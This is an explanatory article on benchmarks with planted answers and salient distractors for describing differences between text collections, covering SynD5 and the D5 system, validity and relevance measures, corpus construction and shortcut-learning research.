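# Synthetic benchmarks with a planted answer and a salient distractor

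## Comparing two collections of text for a stated purpose

A synthetic benchmark with a planted answer and a salient distractor tests AI systems that compare collections of text. The evaluator has a language model write two collections that differ in a known way, which the system must find and describe. The collections also differ in a more conspicuous way that is irrelevant to the question, and the system gets no credit for reporting it. SynD5, a 2023 benchmark of this kind, grew out of an attempt to automate such comparisons, a familiar task for doctors, social scientists and marketing departments.

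Suppose a doctor wants to compare the side effects of two drugs, A and B, using thousands of reports from patients who took one or the other. The doctor could read some of the reports, form a hunch that patients on drug A mention feelings of paranoia more often, and then go back through the pile to count. This is slow, and the hunch depends on which reports the doctor happened to read first. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a task for machines, named D5 after the five d-words in the title.

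The input to a D5 problem is a pair of corpora and a goal. A corpus is a collection of texts. Here, corpus A holds the reports on drug A and corpus B holds those on drug B. The goal says in ordinary language what kind of difference the user wants to find, such as "comparing the side effects of drug A and drug B". The output is one or more predicates. A predicate is a description that is true or false of a single text, like "mentions feelings of paranoia". Offering a predicate as an answer means claiming that it is true more often in corpus A than in corpus B.

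Writing predicates that apply to single texts takes some care. "Is more likely to include slang" describes a whole collection and can't be checked against one text, so the D5 system rewrites it as "includes slang". Other cases are harder to catch. When Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, their system produced "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Read literally, that can only be true of a review of American Airlines, so it would separate the two corpora even if Delta's staff were just as rude.

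### The same task without a goal

A year earlier, members of the same Berkeley group had published a version of the task in which the user states no purpose. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) looks for any short description that fits one collection better than the other. It scores a description by classification accuracy, which is how often, given one random text from each collection, the text judged to fit the description better comes from the collection it is meant to describe.

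Their system had GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, read five texts from each side and complete a sentence about how they differ. Repeating this with different samples gave 60 candidate descriptions, which another model re-ranked by checking each on 400 random pairs of texts. The group tested the system on 54 existing datasets that sort texts into two classes and come with human-written descriptions of one class. Without fine-tuning or re-ranking, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced a description close to the human one among its top five answers on 7% of the datasets. Fine-tuning and re-ranking raised that to 61%, and a 175-billion-parameter version reached 76%.

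Those human descriptions were not always right. One dataset supposedly contrasts subjective with objective sentences, and several research papers had used it that way. The system described the two classes as quotes from film reviews and film plot summaries. Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced the dataset and found that the sentences did come from those sources, so the system's description was more accurate than the human one.

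Without a goal, there is no reason to prefer one true description to another. Zhong, Snell and colleagues opened their talk on the 2022 work by comparing three French sentences with three English ones. "Is in French" is a good answer, but it would not help a user who wanted to know how the two sets differ in topic. The 2022 paper acknowledged that several descriptions can be plausible at once, and left the user to look through a ranked list. D5 lets the user state the purpose of the comparison beforehand, so an answer must be both true and relevant to that purpose.

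### Validity: is the difference real?

The validity of a predicate h is how much more often it is true in corpus A than in corpus B:

V(h) = E_A[T(h, x)] − E_B[T(h, x)]

Here T(h, x) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how certain it is that h is true of the text x, and E_A and E_B are averages over the texts in each corpus. Suppose each corpus contains ten reports on one drug. If six reports in corpus A and one in corpus B clearly mention feelings of paranoia, V = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A predicate that is equally common in both corpora has a validity of 0, and one that is more common in corpus B has a negative validity.

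Many texts are less clear than that, which is why T can take values between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues asked three crowd workers to judge each pairing of a predicate with a text, and scored their answers from 1 for "Certainly Yes" to 0 for "Certainly No", in steps of 0.25. Suppose a seventh patient on drug A wrote of checking the locks all night, and the workers answered "Likely Yes", "Likely Yes" and "Neutral". That report gets (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.67, and the validity of the predicate rises from 0.5 to about 0.57. Workers could also call a pairing confusing, which counted as two scores of 0.5 and so pulled the average for a badly worded predicate closer to 0.5 than a single "Neutral" would.

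Validity is closely related to classification accuracy, the 2022 measure. In the earlier clear-cut example, 60% of the reports in corpus A and 10% of those in corpus B mention paranoia. If we draw one report from each corpus, the chance that only the report from A mentions paranoia is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance that only the report from B does is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The other 42% of draws are ties. If ties count as half, classification accuracy is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. In general, it equals (1 + V) / 2, where V is validity.

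*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) finds candidate differences in another way, by reading thousands of labelled features from inside a language model as it processes each text. The paper still ranks the features by subtracting how often each one occurs in one dataset from how often it occurs in the other.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that a single difference of this kind does not separate how often a habit appears from how accurately it identifies the model. They compare the replies of two language models to the same prompts. A habit that appears in one pair of replies in ten, always in the same model, gives a difference of 0.1. So does a habit that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. Most users would want to know which case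 they have, so Kempf and colleagues report frequency and accuracy separately.

### Relevance: does it answer the question?

A predicate can have the highest possible validity and still be useless. Suppose a student wants to know how the writing style of high-scoring essays (corpus A) differs from that of low-scoring ones (corpus B). The predicate "achieves higher scores" is true of every essay in corpus A and of none in corpus B, so V = 1, but it only restates how the essays were sorted. Similarly, if every patient in the drug reports names their drug, "names drug A" has a validity of 1 but gives the doctor no information about side effects.

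Relevance is how well a difference answers the stated goal. Zhong and colleagues had evaluators grade it 2, 1 or 0, and explained the grades with the essays:

- 2, relevant: "write in first person" is directly a matter of writing style.
- 1, indirectly relevant: "use the word 'I'" is not quite a style, but it points towards one.
- 0, irrelevant: "argue for abortion" concerns what the essay says.

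The evaluators did not know which system had produced which predicate. They graded relevance on the assumption that the predicate was true, which keeps the two measures separate and lets them judge a proposal before anyone has validated it. The drawback is that the relevance grade does not take V into account. A finding that the news of 2008 discusses the economy more than the news of 2007 gets the same grade whether V is 0.99, in which case it matters a good deal, or one in ten million, in which case it hardly matters.

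Relevance is more a matter of judgement than validity is. When three authors graded the same 400 predicates for relevance, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A predicate that does well on both measures may still mislead, because neither measure tests for cause. If doctors tend to prescribe drug A to patients who were already anxious, "mentions feelings of paranoia" will be valid and relevant, even though the drug may have caused none of the paranoia.

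Much of the later work has returned to comparing collections without a stated purpose. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the task to pairs of image collections, asking for concepts that are truer of one set than the other. Kempf and colleagues also have no user's goal to grade against, so they ask language models to rate how interesting and how abstract each difference is. These ratings may filter out trivial differences, but they can't show whether a system would have changed its answer if the user had wanted something else.

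### Proposer and validator

The D5 system first proposes hypotheses freely and then checks them strictly, which its makers compare to the way people study data.

The first-stage model, called the proposer, was a version of GPT-3 in most of Zhong and colleagues' work and GPT-4 in some experiments. Its prompt contains up to 25 texts from each corpus, the goal, and an instruction to list hypotheses. Because a large corpus does not fit into one prompt, the system repeats the request with fresh samples until it has 60 candidate hypotheses. For some prompts, it uses only the texts that a small classifier, trained to tell the two corpora apart, classifies most confidently. This selection does not depend on the goal, so it favours texts that are typical of whatever best separates the corpora.

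The validator then scores each text for how likely each candidate predicate is to hold. Zhong and colleagues used Flan-T5, an openly available model from Google, which they fine-tuned on 3,138 crowd-rated pairs of a predicate and a text. According to the notes published with their code, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.765 with human ratings, up from 0.664 before fine-tuning. The difference between the two corpora's average scores is an estimate of V. The system discards any candidate whose difference could be due to chance, using a strict cutoff of p = 0.001. A predicate that held for six of ten reports in one corpus and one of ten in the other would be discarded (p is about 0.01), but the real corpora in the project average about 17,000 texts.

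The validator receives only a predicate and a text, not the goal. If the proposer's list for the doctor includes both "mentions feelings of paranoia" and "names drug A", the validator will give "names drug A" the higher score. That is correct, because the validator measures only validity, so any preference for side effects has to come from the proposer.

Newer systems keep this division of labour. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding changes in a model's behaviour after it is modified. One model proposes a difference from about 20 paired responses, and another tests the proposal on responses to held-out prompts, without being told which version wrote each response. To check the method, Pope and colleagues planted differences by instructing a model to adopt each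 of 36 personas in turn. In every run, at least one validated description matched the planted persona.

### No answer key

Pope and colleagues could count matches because they had planted the personas themselves. The doctor has no known answer to match against, since there would be little point in running the system if anyone already knew how the side effects of the two drugs differ. So the doctor can't test the system in the usual way, by comparing its output with answers that people wrote in advance.

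Raters can still check a system's answer by estimating its validity on fresh texts and grading its relevance. But this is slow and expensive. Zhong and colleagues spent about $1,500 on crowd workers to estimate the validity of just 21 predicates. It also leaves out everything the system failed to find. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own measures, and one of their experiments illustrates it. They ran two methods on a model given extra training to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Both methods reported real differences from the original model, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but missed the assumption about gender, which rarely showed in the replies. The reports would have looked satisfactory to anyone who didn't know about the training.

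Zhong and colleagues dealt with the problem by building two datasets. SynD5 has 300 problems with generated corpora and known answers, and a language model can grade the results. They call it diagnostic and warn that it might not reflect how useful a system is in real applications. OpenD5 has 675 problems with mostly real texts, from airline reviews to doctors' notes, and no reference answers. The system receives half of each OpenD5 corpus, and people check its findings against the other half.

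## Building corpora whose difference is known in advance

Zhong and colleagues chose the correct answers for SynD5 before the texts were generated. Each is a planted ground truth, which the evaluator knows is correct because they built the data to contain it. For example, the evaluator can ask a language model to write texts about sports for corpus A and texts about art for corpus B. The correct description of how A differs from B is then "is sports-related."

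People make other answer keys after the texts already exist. Someone who writes a reference answer by hand has to say how two collections differ, and may get it wrong, as researchers did when they took film quotes for subjective sentences. Labels in existing data may also be incomplete. An editor may file an article under "arts" to help readers find it, without recording that it is also about politics.

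The simplest case of planting involves a single text. If a listing for a laptop stand mentions a silver finish, an evaluator can change the colour in the accompanying database entry from silver to black and know that the entry is wrong without anyone having to judge it. *SynthAVE* (2026), a dataset for training models to check product details against product text, gets its labels by changing entries this way. SynD5 plants a difference between two collections of texts, so a few texts can miss their assigned topic without making the answer false.

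### SynD5's recipe

Zhong and colleagues built the benchmark in six steps:

1. They chose three dimensions on which texts can differ, and listed 14, 9 and 7 possible values for them. One of the topics is "celebrity love stories", one of the genres is "rap lyrics" and one of the languages is French.
2. They had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts. Each prompt combined one random value from each dimension, as in "Write a rap about a sports team recruiting athletes in French".
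3. For each problem, they drew a target dimension and a distractor dimension at random, and then two values of each, one for corpus A and one for corpus B.
4. They picked 10 texts for each corpus so that the distractor separated the two completely. If the distractor is language, every text in corpus A might be in English and every text in corpus B in French.
5. They drew the target share s, the fraction of texts that carry their corpus's value on the target dimension, from 0.6, 0.8 and 1. At s = 0.6, six of the ten texts in corpus A have the planted topic.
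6. They sometimes added example answers to the problem, such as other topics from the list, to show what kind of answer the goal calls for.

They repeated steps 3 to 6 until they had 300 problems.

The random prompts in step 2 make the assigned topic independent of the assigned language in SynD5's pool. In ordinary writing, topic, form and language are correlated. Few people write rap lyrics about college rankings, and a collection of French news will contain more French politics than a collection of English news. SynD5 has 14 × 9 × 7 = 882 combinations of values, with about 61 texts each on average, so an evaluator can combine any target with any distractor and still find enough texts.

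Anyone rebuilding SynD5 will find its description inconsistent. In the main text, Zhong and colleagues name the dimensions as topic, genre and language. In the appendix they list topic, genre and style, but their examples there are of topic, style and language, with rap lyrics under style. Most likely, "genre" and "style" name the same dimension and the third is language, as in the prompt about the French rap. The released code does not settle the matter. The notes that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues published with it cover the D5 system and the OpenD5 problems but don't mention SynD5. Neither do the notes to a second repository, where Zhong and colleagues keep the OpenD5 data.

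A more important gap is that Zhong and colleagues don't say what the four texts in each corpus that lack the planted value are about when s = 0.6. If their topics are drawn at random from the whole list, the planted predicate has an expected validity of 0.6, because additional sports texts are equally likely in both corpora. If instead the four in corpus A are about art and the four in corpus B are about sports, validity falls to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the problem becomes much harder. Zhong and colleagues use the letter V for both the share and validity, which suggests that they expected the two to be equal and so fits random topics better.

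### One problem in full

The problem below follows the recipe with s = 0.6. Its topics, genres and languages appear in Zhong and colleagues' examples. The texts are invented and shorter than those a language model would write.

The goal is to find out how the two corpora differ in topic.

| Corpus A | Topic, genre | Corpus B | Topic, genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach on the line with my name on a shirt | recruiting athletes, rap | Et l'actrice aima le chanteur plus que sa gloire. | celebrity love, scripture |
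| INT. GYM. The scout slides a contract along the bench. | recruiting athletes, screenplay | INT. LOGE. Le chanteur cache une bague dans le bouquet. | celebrity love, screenplay |
| And the coach said unto the goalkeeper, Come, play for us. | recruiting athletes, scripture | Et la chanteuse quitta la scène pour suivre son bien-aimé. | celebrity love, scripture |
| Scouts in the stands with their eyes on my feet | recruiting athletes, rap | Les flashs crépitent. L'acteur lui prend la main. | celebrity love, screenplay |
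| Three clubs calling, which colours do I wear? | recruiting athletes, rap | Deux stars à Cannes, un seul cœur sur la photo | celebrity love, rap |
| The coach lowers her stopwatch. COACH: You're on the team. | recruiting athletes, screenplay | Et l'acteur pleura sept jours le départ de l'actrice. | celebrity love, scripture |
| Number nine last year, now we're sitting at two | college rankings, rap | EXT. RIVIÈRE. Des bénévoles ramassent du plastique. | environment, screenplay |
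| And they planted cedars where the forest had burned. | environment, scripture | Et le ministre pardonna à son rival. | politicians, scripture |
| The two senators wait for the lift and do not speak. | politicians, screenplay | LA RECTRICE : Nous avons perdu vingt places. | college rankings, screenplay |
| And the college that was first became the tenth. | college rankings, scripture | Et ils rendirent la rivière aux poissons. | environment, scripture |

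The correct answer, "is about a sports team recruiting athletes", is true of six texts in corpus A and none in corpus B, so its validity is 0.6. The tempting wrong answer, "is in English", is true of every text in corpus A and none in corpus B, so its validity is 1. A system that looks only for the clearest difference will report the language.

The genre column shows a third difference, which nobody planted. Four texts in corpus A are raps and only one in corpus B is, so "is a rap" has a validity of 0.3. The recipe leaves this third dimension to chance, which rarely splits ten texts evenly.

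### Re-sorting articles that people wrote

Zhong and colleagues worried that their conclusions might hold only for generated text, so they made a second version of SynD5 from New York Times articles. Each article has one of 9 topic labels, such as politics or arts, and one of 10 location labels, such as Italy. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023) had already used these articles in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, which is about sorting a single collection into groups that suit a stated goal.

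The choice of labels goes back to Meng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Topic Mining via Category-Name Guided Text Embedding*. They started from a large published archive of the newspaper's articles with subject labels. They chose the topics and locations with more than 100 articles each, then kept only the articles with exactly one topic label and exactly one location label.

The evaluator builds a problem from these articles by choosing which ones go into each corpus, without changing their text. For a goal about topic, corpus A might contain ten articles about Italy, at least six on politics, and corpus B ten articles about France, at least six on the arts. The evaluator plants the difference between the corpora, but it depends on labels that someone else assigned for another purpose.

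Cost is a minor factor in choosing between the two methods. The articles already come with labels, and the text GPT-4 wrote can't have cost much, because Zhong and colleagues put the OpenAI bill for their whole project at about $2,500. That is less than twice what they paid crowd workers to check 21 predicates.

The two sources differ far more in how much control they give the evaluator. An evaluator can have a language model write a rap about college rankings in Korean, whereas a newspaper archive contains only what its journalists covered. If a topic has just over 100 articles spread evenly over ten locations, each location has about ten, which is barely enough to fill one corpus at s = 1. Some combinations may have fewer, because Meng and colleagues applied their one-label rule after counting.

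The articles are more natural, since journalists wrote them for readers and they contain the irrelevant detail found in real prose. But they are tidier than a user's real collection would be, because the one-label rule removes articles that cover two topics.

Each method also has its own kind of label error. A language model may not write what the prompt asked for. An editor may label an article correctly but incompletely, for example by tagging a report on cuts to museum budgets as "arts" but not "politics". If that report ends up in corpus B, a predicate about politics will be true of it, and the predicate's validity will be lower than the evaluator intended. Readers can check the newspaper labels for such errors because Wang and colleagues have released their datasets with a label for every text.

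### Editing texts from one pool

Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, get tighter control than either method gives. To test tools that find systematic differences between the outputs of two prompts or two language models, they had a model write many texts from one prompt, split these at random into two halves, and changed words in one or both halves by fixed rules. Because the halves come from the same source, any systematic difference between them must be due to the rules.

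One of their three benchmarks consists of stories about doctors. They kept only the stories in which the doctor was a man, then switched the pronouns in some of them. In one group, half the stories then had male doctors. In the other, the share ranged from 60% to 90%, which gives a predicate like "is about a male doctor" a validity of between 0.1 and 0.4. They started with only male doctors because a model's stories about women doctors might also differ from its stories about men in specialty or plot, and a tool that reported the specialty would be correct but wouldn't match the answer key.

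Rule-based substitution can create only a narrow range of differences. Rules can swap "he" for "she", put "Hi" in place of "Dear Professor" or replace a positive adjective with its opposite, as Hedderich and colleagues did in their three benchmarks. But no list of substitutions will turn a story about recruiting athletes into one about a celebrity romance. To build corpora that differ in topic, an evaluator has to generate or find texts and accept some uncertainty about what else differs along with the topic.

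### Texts that miss their instructions

Zhong and colleagues don't report checking whether the 54,000 texts matched their prompts. If one text in ten missed its assigned topic, nearly half of the problems with s = 0.6 (1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%) would have at least one off-topic text among the six planted in corpus A alone. On average, though, the validity of the planted predicate would only fall from 0.6 to 0.54. Scattered failures like these would make a problem harder, but the planted answer would still be correct.

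Failures do more damage when they cluster. If a model can't write convincing scripture about recruiting athletes and writes about prophets calling their followers instead, every problem that relies on this combination will be wrong in the same way. Random prompts produce many odd combinations. *Optimizing Recommendations using Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports that smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B often combined attributes that don't fit together when generating imaginary requests for film recommendations. One request for a science-fiction thriller cited *The Notebook*, a romance, as a film about artificial intelligence and human emotions. A much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote coherent requests when given detailed instructions and examples.

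How well a model follows an instruction also depends on what the instruction asks for. "Write in French" is easy to obey and check. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) found that matters of degree are harder in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, where they asked models to rewrite texts to be, for example, slightly more formal or much shorter. They used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, and measured error as the straight-line distance between the requested and delivered scores. Across 2,048 requests, Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.45, compared with 0.77 for picking levels at random.

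The simplest check is to have a person or another model read each text without seeing the prompt and name its topic, genre and language. The evaluator then discards the texts that don't match the prompt. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a stricter filter that keeps only the texts whose label a strong model predicts with high confidence. This filter should catch most failures, but it favours obvious examples. If only the most typical sports texts survive, the benchmark will be easier than its target shares suggest.

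Whichever filter is used, the evaluator needs a record of what each text was supposed to contain. In *SPECTRA*, a framework for generating collections to test search engines, Liang (2026) recommends storing this record separately from the prose and using it to check that each passage still expresses the intended facts. Liang's experiments used artificial word-like tokens rather than readable text, so they did not test how well the check works on a language model's writing.

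### Differences nobody planned

Even if every text follows its prompt, two corpora of ten will differ in ways the evaluator did not choose. If half of all the texts in the pool mention a family member, whatever their topic, genre and language, the share that does will differ between two random sets of ten by 0.4 or more about one time in nine, and by 0.6 or more about one time in 85. A reader might notice any of hundreds of properties. Among a hundred that are this common and unrelated to one another, about one should separate the corpora as well as a target planted at s = 0.6.

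Such a difference is real and can be counted in the twenty texts. If it also concerns the target dimension, a system that reports it has given a valid and relevant answer, but that answer still counts as wrong under the answer key. Larger corpora would remove most of these chance differences. With 100 texts on each side, a gap of 0.4 would almost never arise by chance, and the SynD5 pool has more than 400 texts for any pair of values from two dimensions.

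Collecting more texts won't remove a systematic difference. If Claude refused certain prompts about celebrities and GPT-4 did not, the celebrity texts would carry more of GPT-4's habits at any sample size. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) contains a test that evaluators could adapt to find such problems. In one application, a language model guessed which of two groups each document came from and was right for 86% of held-out documents, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. The paper compares this gain with those from 10,000 random shuffles to check whether it was luck, and none of the shuffles did better.

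A classifier would be able to solve a SynD5 problem by language alone, so the evaluator would first have to remove the planted differences. One could take French and English texts with the same assigned topic and genre, translate the French ones into English, and test whether a model can tell the two sets apart. If it can, either the instruction to write in French changed something besides the language, or the model is detecting traces of the translation.

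### Dimensions that move together

Changing a text's genre can also change its content. A rap about recruiting athletes is likely to have slang, boasting and a first-person narrator, and it may focus on money and fame where a screenplay on the same topic focuses on a conversation in a gym. Suppose that genre is the distractor and topic is the target. A system that answers "mentions wealth and status" has said something true about the raps' subject matter, which is what the system was asked to describe. But the difference comes from genre, so the answer key doesn't include it.

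Changing the language can also change the topic. A model asked for a text about a sports team may write about American football in English and soccer in French.

Chang and colleagues measured this kind of side effect directly. Suppose a user wants a text to be more formal by 0.4 and no harder to read, and the model raises both formality and reading difficulty by 0.3. The increase in formality is a quarter less than the user requested, and the unrequested increase in difficulty is just as large. Their measure of side effects runs from 0 for none to 1 when all the movement is at right angles to the request, and this rewrite scores 0.71.

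The lowest highlighted median was 0.72, again for Llama 3.3 70B. This partly reflects poor balance among the requested changes, because each request in the main test involved three of the four properties. But the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed a similar pattern, and larger models had the problem too. The tested models included GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to the model used to help write SynD5.

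Telling a model to change nothing else did not help, but sampling many rewrites and keeping the one closest to the request did. Chang and colleagues consider this costly for everyday use, but the cost matters less to someone building a benchmark, who generates the texts once. However, the selection can only correct for properties the evaluator thought to measure.

Newer methods reduce the problem without removing it. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tests a technique for adjusting two traits of a model's output independently. In one experiment with power and coordination, adjusting one trait still affected the other, although much less than with a simpler technique. The result also depended on which trait came first.

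Newspaper articles also contain correlations that no prompt introduced. When Meng and colleagues used an older topic-modelling method to find words characteristic of Canada, the results included "sports", "games" and "players". They counted these words as errors because none is specific to Canada. The words may also reflect the kind of news from Canada that the newspaper printed. An evaluator who uses Canada and Britain as a distractor can control the share of articles labelled as sport, but not the many smaller differences in coverage of the two countries.

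Generated texts help here because the pool contains every topic in every genre. To check whether raps mention money more often than screenplays do, the evaluator can compare the two genres within each topic, such as recruiting athletes, celebrity romances and college rankings. If 60% of the raps and 20% of the screenplays mention money, whatever the topic, genre alone gives "mentions money" a validity of 0.4. The evaluator can then avoid pairing those two genres when the goal is about topic, or add "mentions money" to the answers that count as correct.

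## What makes a distractor salient

In the problem about athletes and celebrities, language is a salient distractor only if a system is likely to report it. Zhong and colleagues call the distractor difference in SynD5 "more salient" and rely on this to penalise systems that ignore the goal, but they do not define or measure salience.

A difference can be salient because it divides the two corpora cleanly (its separation) or because a particular system notices it easily (its availability). If every text in corpus A had an even number of words and every text in corpus B had an odd number, the separation would be perfect, but almost no reader would notice. If two of the ten texts in corpus A were entirely in capital letters, most readers would notice at once, although the separation would be only 0.2. SynD5's recipe fixes the distractor's separation but does not control its availability.

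The D5 system's proposer depends on availability because it can only suggest differences that it detects. The validator depends on separation, which it measures by scoring each suggestion's estimated validity. When Zhong and colleagues tested the system on SynD5, the version with a validator returned the highest-scoring suggestion, and the version without one returned a suggestion at random.

### Separation in SynD5

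The distractor always has a validity of 1, as "is in English" did in the worked problem. The planted answer's validity is less certain, because some texts aren't about their corpus's assigned topic, and Zhong and colleagues don't say what those texts are about.

Suppose the planted topic is sports for corpus A and art for corpus B. If the remaining texts in each corpus have unrelated topics, the validity of "is sports-related" equals the target share s. If they have the other corpus's planted topic, the validity is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. For the three shares in SynD5 (0.6, 0.8 and 1), the validity is then 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

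In their appendix, Zhong and colleagues give the share for corpus A as V but the share for corpus B as f, which they never define. The f is probably a slip, because the main text gives the same share for both corpora. If f were a separate number and the remaining texts carried the other corpus's topic, the validity of the planted answer would be s + f − 1.

At s = 1 no texts are left over, so the uncertainty disappears and the planted answer has a validity of 1, the same as the distractor. Zhong and colleagues drew s evenly from three values, so this happens in about 100 of the 300 problems. In those problems, the distractor is no more salient than the target in terms of separation. A validator would still have to rank one of them first, and the order would depend on how confidently it classified the texts. If it gave each English text a 99% probability of being in English but each sports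 text only a 90% probability of being about sports, it would rank the language difference higher.

### What ten texts can show

With ten texts on each side, a small difference may be impossible to tell from chance. To check, we can split all twenty texts at random into two groups of ten and see how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real corpora do. The table shows the result for each version of the planted difference, assuming that no unrelated text is about sports.

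| Target share | Remaining texts | Sports texts in A and B | Validity | Random deals with a gap at least as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | other corpus's topic | 6 and 4 | 0.2 | 2 in 3 |
| 0.6 | unrelated topics | 6 and 0 | 0.6 | 1 in 92 |
| 0.8 | other corpus's topic | 8 and 2 | 0.6 | 1 in 43 |
| 0.8 | unrelated topics | 8 and 0 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 1 | none | 10 and 0 | 1 | 1 in 92,000 |

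If corpus A has six sports texts and the other corpus has four, the difference is what we would expect from chance. Mentions of a family member, the unplanned difference in the earlier example, would differ by at least as much about half the time. If the other corpus has no sports texts, the difference is hard to attribute to chance, even though the share in corpus A is the same.

A system that counted carefully could still get the six-against-four problem right, because sports texts do outnumber art texts in corpus A. The goal would also help, because a system looking for topics would find only two across the twenty texts and would only need to decide which was more common in corpus A. Without the goal, little would distinguish this difference from dozens of others of the same size. The difference would also fail the strict significance test that Zhong and colleagues apply to real corpora.

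The distractor always splits the texts ten to none. Measured by separation, the distractor is therefore more salient, as assumed, in about two-thirds of the problems, by a margin of 0.2 to 0.8.

### Predictivity and availability

Separation alone does not determine which difference a system uses. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied separation and availability independently in small neural networks. They call separation "predictivity", meaning how often a feature indicates the correct class.

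Hermann and colleagues created artificial examples that each belonged to one of two classes and contained two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature indicated the correct class 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut did so equally often or less. The researchers mixed both numbers into a list of 100 values, which was the network's only input. To make the shortcut more available, they multiplied its contribution to the list.

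After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified 900 test points that covered a grid of feature combinations, including many where the two features indicated different classes. Hermann and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the shortcut and subtracted how much the statistically best classifier would have relied on it. They call this difference shortcut bias. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the network relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best classifier would.

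When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was available enough, they could favour it even when it was less accurate than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues found this with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times, and their example network had a bias of 0.53 towards the shortcut. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while linear ones, which can only add and scale their inputs, had very little.

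Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for how the two properties trade off in an idealised network with one hidden layer. The network responds more strongly to whichever feature has the larger value of a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore responds more strongly to the less accurate feature once that feature's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so this threshold is only a rough guide.

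Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They trained a standard image classifier on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, and it relied too much on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable clue. With photographs of birds, it relied too much on the background, and shrinking the background or removing its colour made it more accurate when bird and background indicated different answers.

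If language models behave similarly, perfect separation does not guarantee that a system will report the distractor. A topic that only six in ten texts share could still be the first thing the system detects. When the two differences tie at s = 1, availability determines which one the system reports.

Availability also depends on what a model has learned before. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others even after learning all of them. The strength depends partly on how complex and how common a feature is, and on when the network learned it. *Representation biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which training a network on a hard feature first narrowed the gap between that feature and an easier one. A distractor that is salient for one model may therefore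 be less salient for another.

### When two features tie in a prompt

Unlike the networks in these experiments, GPT-3, the proposer in D5, is not trained on the corpora it compares. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 in a situation much like the tie at s = 1.

The model received 16 labelled texts that fit two rules equally well. For example, the texts labelled 1 might be positive film reviews and those labelled 0 negative restaurant reviews, so the labels could stand for sentiment or for subject. The model then labelled 1,200 new texts on which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, which it would label 1 if it followed sentiment and 0 if it followed subject.

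When classifying reviews, the original GPT-3 and a version trained to follow instructions both generally followed sentiment, whether the competing feature was the review's subject, its length, its final punctuation mark or the presence of a word like "food". With online comments that could be sorted either by toxicity or by features such as the religion they mentioned, neither version had a clear preference. In tasks with pairs of texts, the original tended to follow shallow clues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version tended to follow meaning.

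In these experiments, both features in every pair separated the examples perfectly, so the preferences came from availability. The results also show that a model doesn't always pick the most superficial feature. However, Si and colleagues did not test language against topic, and labelling a text is a different task from putting a difference into words.

Stating the intended rule helped only the instruction-trained version of GPT-3. Averaged across tasks, that version followed the alternative rule, such as length or punctuation, on 30.5% of texts without an instruction and on 54.7% when told to use it. The original GPT-3 went from 46.9% to 44.5%. A highly available distractor can therefore mislead a model even when the prompt states the goal. These results date from January 2023, and current models follow instructions far better.

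### Counting words

Zhong and colleagues give an example in which a difference in language hid differences in topic. They compared D5 with Naive Bayes, a much older method based on how often each word occurs in two collections. From Naive Bayes they took the five words that best distinguished the collections. When the goal was to find topical differences between an English corpus and a German one, it picked out common words such as "the" and "die", a German word for "the".

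In the invented problem about athletes and celebrities, for example, the word "the" appears in eight of the ten English texts and in none of the French ones. The topic is spread over many words, so even "coach" appears in only three texts. A method that looks at one word at a time will therefore detect the difference in language long before the difference in topic.

Deleting common words from the results would not solve the problem. "Coach" would then move up the list, but it would do so even if every French text were also about coaches, because the French texts would contain a different word for them. When the texts are in two languages, differences in vocabulary are almost no evidence of differences in topic unless someone translates the texts first.

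Naive Bayes does better when single words identify the target. Zhong and colleagues found that "yo" indicated rap, and that "rank" and "higher" suggested college rankings. Biblical scripture was harder to detect because its style lies mainly in its sentence structure. Genre can therefore be a stronger distractor for Naive Bayes when one corpus is rap than when one is scripture, even though the separation is 1 in both cases.

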